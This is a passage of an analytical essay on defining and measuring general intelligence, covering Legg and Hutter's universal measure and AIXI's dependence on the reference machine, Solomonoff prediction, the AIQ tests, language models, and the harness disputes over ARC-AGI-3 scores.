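*On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six existing definitions and proposes a new one, in which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. AIXI already combines the two, so the new definition may differ little from an older one, although the paper describes in more detail how agents benefit.

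Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. Hutter starts with the ideal agent and then approximates it with the computers we have. Wang thinks designers should start from scarcity because it changes the problem so much. Either approach could produce better systems. The rivals also disagree about whether a machine's current scores predict how it will handle something unfamiliar, and researchers could test this by giving a new kind of task to systems with equal scores.

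The argument about embedded agents is partly mathematical, and it has made the most progress. Hutter himself now works on AIXI's failures as a model of an agent inside its world, so the open question is how best to fix AIXI.

Wang thinks systems built to fit very different definitions have different goals, so it is meaningless to ask which is more intelligent. This seems too strong. NARS and a program based on AIXI could both play an unfamiliar game under the same time limit, and their designers would learn something from the result, even if they disagreed about whether it measured intelligence.

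## Whether the universal measure is objective

People who define AGI by ten human abilities have to decide which abilities to include and how many points each one deserves. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid such decisions with their universal measure, Υ, which covers all computable environments and so needs no list of abilities that humans value. Υ relies on the concept of computation, but all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. Legg and Hutter took this as a sign that computation is a fundamental property and not the product of one culture, and they wrote that Υ "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

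The same list of Υ's properties includes a difficulty. The environments' weights depend on the choice of reference machine, so switching machines may move a lower-ranked agent above a higher-ranked one. Υ is still objective in the sense that once someone has chosen the machine, nobody's opinion affects the score, whereas the result of a Turing test depends on what a judge thinks.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

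Legg and Hutter rely on the invariance theorem to limit how much the measure depends on the choice of machine. Under this theorem, switching machines changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant *c*, the length of a program that translates between them.

Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the strength of this guarantee depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer strings, the constant stops mattering, since a difference of 1,000 bits is trivial for a string whose complexity is a million bits. But if we fix the string first, we can find two machines that give it complexities as far apart as we like.

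Υ is in the weaker position, because its largest weights belong to environments with very short programs. Each weight is 2^(−K), so *c* extra bits can divide a weight by 2^*c*. Ten extra bits can divide it by 1,024, and a hundred can divide it by more than 10^30.

In the earlier example of the chess specialist and the simple learner, suppose a second machine has chess as a built-in instruction with a two-bit code, and needs longer programs for the two simple patterns.

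| Environment | Bits on the first machine | Bits on the second machine | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest pattern | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Next pattern | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ on the first machine** | | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.231** |
| **Υ on the second machine** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.001** |

On the second machine the specialist scores 1/4, and the learner scores 0.9/1,024 + 0.2/4,096, which is about 0.001. The specialist now leads by a factor of more than 200, as the learner did on the first machine. Neither agent has changed its behaviour, and no program length has changed by more than 8 bits, so an invariance theorem with a constant of only 8 would allow this reversal.

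Most programmers would call the second machine contrived. But it can still run every program, so the theorem applies to it as it does to any other universal machine.

### Machines that mislead AIXI

The choice of machine matters less for prediction. Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited total error on any computable sequence, and a different machine only adds a constant to the limit. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that it was wrong about the actions it didn't take.

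Hutter's co-authorship gives this paper unusual weight, because he invented AIXI and had proved some of the results that the paper undermines. The paper describes its findings as "entirely negative".

The first theorem concerns an agent with a finite lifetime, for which only the rewards in the first *m* steps count. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which every program begins with *m* extra bits, each of which determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at one step. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so whichever action the agent takes, there is a 50% chance that the machine treats it as the other one. Every way of behaving is therefore optimal, and AIXI's actions depend on how it breaks ties. The machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than *m* bits. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime is extended on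 the same machine.

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the dogmatic prior, also works for agents that live forever. It starts with any policy (a rule for acting) that a program can carry out, however foolish. They define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. They call this permanent lack of reward "hell". The prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

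As long as the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence can reduce the probability of hell, which stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so disobeying is worth less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects obeying to be worth more than 0.01.

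In the earlier example with two buttons, AIXI tried the uncertain button B because it might learn something useful. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior in favour of button A, which always gives a reward of 0.5, would never try B, even if B gave 1 every time. That choice would still be rational given its beliefs. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will be right only a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time. The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

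*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior. It prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

### Rigged scores and a trivial credential

The dogmatic prior has awkward consequences for Υ. For any computable agent, there is a machine on which AIXI performs almost exactly as that agent does in every environment. If the agent is very bad, this AIXI's Υ, measured on an ordinary machine, can be as close as we like to the lowest possible.

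We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure so that AIXI scores badly. Leike and Hutter identify AIXI's first action and give nearly all the weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and maximum reward forever after any other. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so Υ depends almost entirely on the first action.

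Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can also come within a chosen margin of the highest score on some machine. On a machine with a dogmatic prior in favour of doing nothing, the idle agent earns no more than it did before, but the highest score falls close to the idle agent's because agents that act differently end up in hell.

The main argument for AIXI had been Hutter's proof that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg had warned that many agents might be Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is.

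Their proof is by contradiction. If a rival did at least as well as some agent in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to behave differently at some point. A short program can define an environment that leads both to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to any agent that acts like the original and nothing to any other. The rival does worse in this "buddy environment", which contradicts the assumption. Every agent has buddy environments, including one that acts at random or does nothing.

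The same construction extends the reversal in the chess example to any two agents that choose differently at some point while there are still rewards to collect. One machine can give nearly all its weight to a buddy of the first agent, and another can do the same for the second, so each agent outranks the other on some machine.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They still think it may serve as a gold standard for AI, but anyone who uses it as one has to specify the machine.

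Making the agent explore more solves part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp provably learns to do well on any machine in the limited sense that the gap between what it can expect to earn and the most it could earn from its current position shrinks to zero on average. But an agent that falls into a pit with no rewards also closes this gap, since no agent could earn anything there. BayesExp also has to try actions that are, by its own estimates, probably very harmful or dangerous. These methods improve the agent, but Υ still depends on the machine as much as before.

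### Whether simplicity deserves more weight

Υ's dependence on a machine would be less worrying if there were an independent argument that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's theory seems to contain one. His predictor gives more weight to simple explanations, and he proved that it converges on the truth, so favoring simplicity apparently leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff's result doesn't justify Occam's razor. He uses a theorem showing that Solomonoff's predictors are also weighted mixtures of all effective hypotheses, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate. Such a mixture converges on the truth whenever the true hypothesis is in it with a weight above zero. Solomonoff's result therefore means that if an effective process generates the data, a predictor that assumes an effective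 process will succeed, and the argument for this doesn't depend on simplicity.

Suppose we swap two weights in the earlier example of a sequence that begins 1111, so that "four ones, then zeros" gets 1/8 and "all ones" gets 1/256. The predictor now favors the more complicated hypothesis and gives the next symbol only a 4% chance of being 1. If the ones continue, it makes one bad mistake and drops the wrong hypothesis. After five more ones, it gives "all ones" a probability of over 98%. The original weights avoided the mistake because the sequence was in fact simple. Favoring simple hypotheses helps if the world is simple, but that is what was in question.

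In his more recent chapter, Sterkenburg adds that every predictor prefers simplicity under some way of measuring description length. The rule "prefer the simpler hypothesis" therefore rules out no predictor until someone chooses a description language. His doctoral thesis, *Universal prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018), had already called the idea of simplicity as compressibility problematic.

He has refuted only one argument for Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter also appealed to ordinary reasoning and IQ tests, and that argument still supports giving simple environments more weight. But it doesn't show that every extra bit should halve the weight, or which machine to use to count the bits.

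In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject even the general preference for simplicity. They write that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely. They observe that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society, and that people differ enormously in what they call simple. They also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when they could make predictions under every plausible one.

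That last question is not an objection to universal AI, because universal AI keeps all the hypotheses. The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, since Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed. Their doubt about the foundation is harder to answer, and Sterkenburg's analysis supports that doubt.

Decision theory, which Dominitz and Manski prefer, also has difficulty with so many environments. In their account, a decision-maker first eliminates any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. Nearly everyone accepts this step, but there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. If the possible situations include all computable environments, no policy can be eliminated, because of the buddy environments. The choice then depends entirely on how the decision-maker weighs the environments, which was the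 original point of disagreement.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems give a more general reason to expect that some assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a program has to predict three bits, one after another, and all eight sequences are equally likely. Under any rule, each prediction is right for half of the sequences, so every rule averages 1.5 correct predictions. The theorems extend this idea to many kinds of learning, though their form depends on the problem and on what counts as success.

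Bruce Edmonds used these theorems to argue against a universal measure, and Legg replied that Υ's weights are unequal. Equal weights wouldn't be neutral either. Treating every sequence of bits as equally likely means assuming that the bits come from a fair coin, in which case past bits give no information about future ones and nobody can learn anything.

Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The theorems do not apply to Υ because its weights favour some environments over others, so the weights are an assumption of this kind. Legg cannot use them to answer Edmonds and also claim that they favour none.

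### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth connects the choice of machine with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and we have already observed it, or if it is blue and we have not yet observed it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" predicts that the next one will be blue. The green hypothesis seems simpler, but it might not be in a language with "grue" as a basic word. Likewise, on some "gruesome" machines, "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros forever".

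Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can reply, based on a convergence theorem, that the difference fades with evidence. If two predictors assign zero probability to the same outcomes, each assigns probability 1 to their predictions eventually converging. All ideal Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because by the invariance theorem each assigns any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that another assigns to it. The convergence theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so it doesn't justify expecting the next emerald to be green.

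No program can compute these ideal priors. The usual answer is to approximate them, for example by ending the search for short programs after a set time. Neth accepts both this reply and the appeal to convergence for the sake of argument, but shows that they conflict, because approximations don't always converge.

His proof uses an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that computes the predictor's next forecast and prints the symbol given the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, and two approximations may fail on different ones. If they do, the convergence theorem no longer applies to them, and a later result of Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least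 one of the two must give some probability to their moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

We could accept only approximations that all miss the same patterns, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was meant to exclude none. Its defenders must therefore choose between a predictor that nobody can use, whose predictions converge whichever language is chosen, and a usable one whose predictions may always depend on that choice.

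The choice of machine is a more serious problem for Υ than for Solomonoff's predictor. Predictions from different ideal priors converge as evidence comes in, but Υ always uses the initial weights. The chess specialist still scores 0.25 on the second machine and the learner about 0.001, however long they play. A practical test would also need computable weights, so its designer would have to choose both a machine and a way to approximate the weights.

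### The search for a natural machine

To exclude contrived reference machines, Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, measured by the number of its internal states and symbols. This would probably exclude a machine with chess built in. But there are other ways to measure a machine's complexity, so the limit requires another choice of the kind they wanted to avoid.

Markus Müller looked for a way to measure how natural each universal machine is without first choosing one as a reference. He considered a process that jumps at random from one machine to another, where a jump is more likely if the current machine needs only a short program to imitate the next one. If the jumps settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent on each machine could measure how natural it was. In 2010 Müller showed that no stable pattern exists. Leike and Hutter call his attempt remarkable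 but unsuccessful.

Hutter earlier proposed accepting a machine only if a short program on a reference machine can imitate it. He and Leike also consider the reverse requirement, that a short program on the new machine can imitate the reference machine. They concede that both rules still leave the problem of choosing the reference machine.

Judging by their figures, the rules wouldn't exclude much either. With ε = 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine needs a longer program to imitate the dogmatic one, because that program has to describe the ordinary machine and the enforced policy. But a policy such as "do nothing" is easy to describe, so even limiting program length in both directions might not exclude this prior.

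Sterkenburg doubts that the search can restore objectivity even if it succeeds. Solomonoff's theory treats all universal machines as equally good, so an argument for one of them has to come from outside the theory and would look much like an argument for a particular bias. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to ask which biases their methods have and when those biases are appropriate. That seems to me like good practical advice, though it doesn't prove that no natural machine exists.

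### Capable agents and the need for some weighting

Legg and Hutter also expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. This may be true, but nobody has proved it, and it is false if extended to all reference machines, since even AIXI scores almost 0 on a suitably rigged one. The expectation is plausible because an agent that did well in almost every environment would keep a high score however the environments were weighted. But no agent can do well in every environment. If one environment permanently stops rewarding agents that press A first, and another does the same to agents that press B first, an agent that succeeds in one will fail in the other.

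A more modest reply is that it is unfair to blame Υ for having a weighting, since any measure that reduces many performances to a single number needs one. IQ tests combine verbal and spatial problems in proportions that their designers chose, and Legg and Hutter describe the weighting of different areas as a fundamental problem.

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. They have to decide how much weight to give rent compared with bread, and different weights give a different rate. They publish the weights, and few people call the result worthless. Someone who reports a value of Υ could likewise publish the reference machine. Υ would then be a family of measures, one for each machine, and the claim that it involves no subjective criteria would have to be withdrawn.

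Statisticians can defend the basket of goods in a price index by surveying what people buy, but Legg and Hutter have no similar survey of the environments that agents encounter. Using one would also tie their measure to a particular kind of life, which they wanted to avoid. Without such a survey, two people who prefer different reference machines can appeal to little except their sense of what is natural. They could still compare agents using several machines that both find reasonable, and trust only the rankings that stay the same.

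## Whether research needs a definition

A definition can depend on an arbitrary choice and still be worth having, so Υ's dependence on the choice of reference machine doesn't settle whether Legg and Hutter were right to want a definition. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a way to judge such cases as explications, which replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one that can take its place in science. One of his examples was "fish", which used to cover whales until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that left them out. They did so because cold-blooded animals with gills have so much else in common that there was more to say about them as a group, not because they had discovered that earlier speakers were wrong about their own word.

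### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap said a new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Wang applies all four criteria to intelligence. To be similar enough, a definition has to count ordinary people as intelligent, allow for intelligent animals and machines, and exclude a program that sorts names. It can ignore advertisers' use of "intelligent" to mean only that a product is better than the previous one.

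An exact definition of intelligence can't rely on "mind" or "thinking" unless someone defines those words first. A formula makes a definition more exact, but people still have to interpret it. Mathematicians agree on the axioms of probability, for example, but people still argue about what a 70% chance of rain means. Wang considers a definition fruitful if designers can use it to decide which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. He values simplicity mainly because simple concepts are easier to use.

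Υ is simple, and it is exact once someone has chosen the machine. It matches the everyday concept less well, as its low score for Deep Blue shows. Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, is closer to ordinary usage in some respects but gives no number. Wang admits that the requirements conflict and that each researcher weighs them subjectively, so they don't settle which definition is better. But Υ, like the zoologists' concept of fish, has to be fruitful enough to justify departing from ordinary usage.

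Wang also argues that anyone who claims to do AI has a working definition of intelligence, even if it is unstated and shows only in their choice of goals and tests. This argument stretches the word "definition", since people who only want better translations may have no opinion on whether translating takes intelligence.

### Computability and life

Alan Turing declined to define thinking in 1950, but 14 years earlier he had defined computation, with great success. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. If someone had found one, nobody would have needed a definition of "procedure", because other mathematicians could have followed the steps and checked the answers. Proving that no such procedure exists does require a definition, because the proof has to cover every possible procedure, including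 those nobody has thought of.

Turing reached his definition of computation by analysing what a clerk can do with pencil and paper. The clerk sees only a few symbols at a time, can be in only a limited number of states of mind, and changes the page one small step at a time. A simple machine can do all of this, and Turing proved that no such machine can solve Hilbert's problem. Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier from a very different definition, and the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. Kurt Gödel had doubted Church's definition but accepted Turing's, because the analysis of the clerk persuaded him that it left nothing out.

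Universal AI has produced some results of this kind. Leike and Hutter could not have proved that every agent is Pareto optimal without exact definitions of agents and environments. But Υ has less support than Turing's definition. Turing argued from limits that apply to anyone who calculates, whereas Legg and Hutter argued from what ten experts had written. No independent definition has turned out to agree with Υ either, which also weakened the comparison with randomness.

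Biology is the standard counterexample, since biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. Growth, reproduction and metabolism appear on most lists of criteria, but mules can't reproduce, fires grow and spread, and viruses reproduce only inside host cells. Darwin still explained how species change, and Watson and Crick still worked out the structure of DNA. Wang himself mentions biology as a field whose boundaries formed gradually.

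However, biologists had an advantage that AI researchers lack. All known organisms are related and use much the same chemistry, so a discovery about bacteria often holds for elephants too, and hardly anyone disputes which things are alive. The definition starts to matter when people look for life beyond Earth. In the 1990s, scientists advising NASA adopted a working definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. A machine is more like a possible organism on another planet than a newly discovered beetle. Biology therefore supports studying how particular systems work without defining intelligence, but it helps less with comparing a machine to a person.

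### An attempt to measure Υ

In 2011 Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned Υ into a working test, which they describe in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They avoided the infinite sum and the incalculable weights by writing programs at random, as in Solomonoff's prior, and using each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so simple environments dominate without anyone having to work out their complexity. An agent's score is then just its average reward over the sample:

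estimated Υ(π) = (reward in environment 1 + … + reward in environment *N*) / *N*

Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine because almost any random string of those symbols will run. On each turn, the program reads the agent's action and writes two numbers, a reward between −100 and 100 and then an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, which left about 90% of programs.

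Each program ran twice, the second time with the sign of its rewards reversed. An environment that gives a reward of 40 whatever the agent does therefore also appears as one that gives −40, and an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, and used it to rank six agents. In trials of 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, scored highest. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation, came next. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores everything it observes, came fifth, and the random agent came last. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer came first because its more complicated model of the world took longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to search for plans consistently raised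 its score.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. The result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the test is correct, because they would presumably have suspected the test if Freq had beaten MC-AIXI. They acknowledge that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. They also tried only one reference machine. Small changes to it, such as swapping the order of the reward and the observation, had little effect on the results, but a very different machine might have changed them more.

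Legg and Veness's sample is also relevant to the objection that simple environments count for too much. Almost 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than 5 were not very interesting. But a substantial share had 20 or more, and once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them.

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský reran the AIQ test. His scores for Freq and the versions of Q-learning matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of available actions seemed to affect the results, which Legg and Veness had not found. He judged the test reliable overall, though dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings, and he thought its environments might not be complex enough. In a review from the same year, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence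 of Artificial Systems*, he still considered AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence then available, but it never became a standard benchmark.

Legg and Hutter's definition may have had more influence as a goal. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, became famous for a program that learned 49 Atari games with the same algorithm and settings for each, a modest version of succeeding in a wide range of environments. The games came from a collection that Veness had helped to create for testing general agents. But people had designed those games for human players, and the researchers compared the program's scores with a human tester's and did not need to weight the games by Kolmogorov complexity.

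### People who scored no better than Q-learning

AIQ was a test for programs, but *Measuring universal intelligence*, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, had already proposed a test in 2010 that people could take as well. They called it an "anytime" test because an examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. New Atlas describes it as suitable for any subject, biological or not, whatever its age, speed or level of intelligence. To cover this range, the test has to adapt, so it starts with short, easy environments and moves to longer, harder ones if the subject does well.

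Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tested a prototype on people and on Q-learning. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had three to nine randomly connected places, and rewards and punishments moved among them along a fixed random path. The people did no better than Q-learning.

Javier Insa Cabrera's master's thesis from the same project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), had set two criteria for success. The test should give coherent results for a standard algorithm, and the gap between people's results and the algorithm's should match the real difference in intelligence one would expect. The trial failed the second criterion, since hardly anyone thinks a simple table of learned values is as intelligent as a person.

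Legg and Veness suspect that the environments explain the result. The environments had simple but random patterns, which algorithms handle well. People do well by expecting solid objects, familiar causes and other people, but those expectations are useless in a world of nine randomly connected places. Legg and Veness add that these environments came from a much smaller class than Υ covers, so the result doesn't refute Υ.

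That defence is fair, but Legg had doubted that people would score very high on Υ. A faithful test might therefore also give people about the same score as Q-learning, and Υ would then do badly on Carnap's first requirement. Legg and Veness report no trial of AIQ with people. They couldn't make sense of many of the longer environments themselves, so we can't assume that people would have scored higher than Q-learning.

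The failure showed that a mathematical basis doesn't guarantee a useful test. The choice of environments matters at least as much, and the theory gives limited help in choosing them. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conceded that some earlier attempts to derive tests from formal definitions had not produced universal ones.

Some of the same researchers then turned to social environments. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) had several learning algorithms cooperate and compete. They took the idea from the Darwin–Wallace distribution, a proposed weighting that favours environments containing other agents. A short random program will rarely contain anything like another mind, but human intelligence probably evolved in large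 part for living among other minds. The correction was sensible, though the idea behind it came from biology rather than from Υ.

### Language models and Solomonoff's theory

Meanwhile, AI progressed much faster through a method that required no agreement about what intelligence is. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, as engineers adjust it to reduce its errors. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the recent boom to the transformer, a network design from 2017. For several years, models based on it improved simply because developers added data and computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited the company's GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

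This is the best evidence so far for AI100's guess that the field did well without a definition. But these engineers did have an exact target, prediction error, though it wasn't a definition of intelligence. They could measure it to several decimal places and tell within hours whether a change had reduced it.

Defenders of universal AI can reply, with good reason, that Solomonoff's theory recommends this target. If a predictor gives probability *q* to the symbol that comes next, the usual measure of its error is −log₂ *q* bits. The sum of these errors over a text almost exactly equals the number of bits needed to store the text with the predictor's help. Training a language model therefore means searching for a model that compresses text well, and Solomonoff's prior rests on the same connection between prediction and short descriptions.

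The measure also explains why predicting text might require real abilities. Turing's imaginary player got a sum wrong, and the correct answer was 105721. A model that can't do arithmetic and gives each digit a probability of one tenth needs 3.3 bits for each of the six digits, or about 20 bits in all. A model that can add and gives each correct digit a probability of 99% needs less than a tenth of a bit in all. Training pushes the model towards the lower total, and adding is the most compact way to reach it for sums that weren't in its training data.

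*Language Modeling Is Compression*, a 2023 paper by Grégoire Delétang, Hutter, Veness and others, describes using a language model trained mainly on text to compress fragments of photographs and recordings of speech. The model reduced the images to 43% of their original size and the recordings to 16%, better than PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for those jobs. This fits the idea that predicting text teaches a model something general. However, the figures leave out the size of the model, which has 70 billion parameters and takes up more than 100 gigabytes. Under Solomonoff's theory, every bit of a hypothesis counts against it.

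The link is also limited evidence that the theory is useful, because predicting the next symbol is an older idea than Solomonoff's prior. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a text, and engineers used statistical predictors in speech recognition for decades before the transformer. Some leading researchers have thought in Solomonoff's terms. For example, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used Kolmogorov complexity in a 2023 talk to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. But his explanation doesn't show that the theory led researchers to try this kind of learning.

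A program can share an objective with Solomonoff's predictor without being much like it. For example, a program that only counts how often each letter follows another can be judged by the same error measure. Solomonoff's theorem is about a mixture of all computable hypotheses, so it doesn't cover a single trained network of fixed size.

Another claim of universal AI is that prediction is only half of intelligence, and the history of language models partly supports it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the latest base models, which answer without reasoning at length first, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzles. Progress came with models such as o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained, by rewarding good results, to work through a problem before answering. Hutter's theory combines prediction and reward in roughly this way. But reinforcement learning was already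 in use before he formulated the theory, so it deserves more credit for describing a combination that works than for leading anyone to it. It would deserve more credit if it predicted something surprising about language models, such as which abilities are hard for them to learn.

### What counts as the agent

The lack of a definition is a bigger problem when someone has to judge whether a particular system counts as intelligent. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark based on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

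It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on how many actions the player takes. If a person typically finishes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

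The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The best AI system scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In an extreme example from *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one variant of a game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke. On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that scores with such harnesses mostly reflect the ingenuity of their designers, and it planned to keep them out of its official results.

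OpenAI objected in July that the official set-up was a handicap. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only its brief notes to help. It also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but both changes were general features of its products and contained no advice about the games.

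In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's percentage scores on the semi-private games at six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
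|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

With the adapter, changing the reasoning effort hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

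Astra's score depends on what counts as the agent. Under Legg and Hutter's framework, the model with its notes and the model with a full memory would be two different agents, each with its own score. That removes any contradiction, but it doesn't determine which agent people mean when they ask how intelligent Astra is. People keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody calls that outside help, which is a good argument for the higher score. The Standard harness has the advantage of testing every company's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize now reports both figures because they measure different things.

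The boundary is even less clear when a model builds its own tools. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no computer to program. But most people would give a person credit for writing a program that solved a maze.

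A similar question is when learning starts. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But that count starts with the first move of the game and leaves out everything the model learned in training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle from one of the earlier benchmarks, used the correct code numbers for the colours although its instructions didn't mention them. This suggests that it had seen similar puzzles before. Chollet's original formula would count such preparation against a system, but action counts don't, so even people who accept ARC Prize's definition could disagree about whether Astra meets it.

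In a statement that OpenAI published at the launch, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The foundation still declined to call it AGI. It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The foundation didn't change its standard by declining, because "any skill a human can" includes skills that no puzzle game requires. But for the same reason, its benchmark can't show that a system has met its definition of AGI.

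Others used different criteria. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back and decide that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools, while the AGI Society found that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. Forrester granted that the learning lasts only one session and that the collaboration is unreliable.

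*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found the same pattern with older systems. It checked whether several families of definitions supported the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological tests or learning efficiency did not. Judging it by economic definitions would require evidence that machines were replacing workers. One author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem without measuring how common it is.

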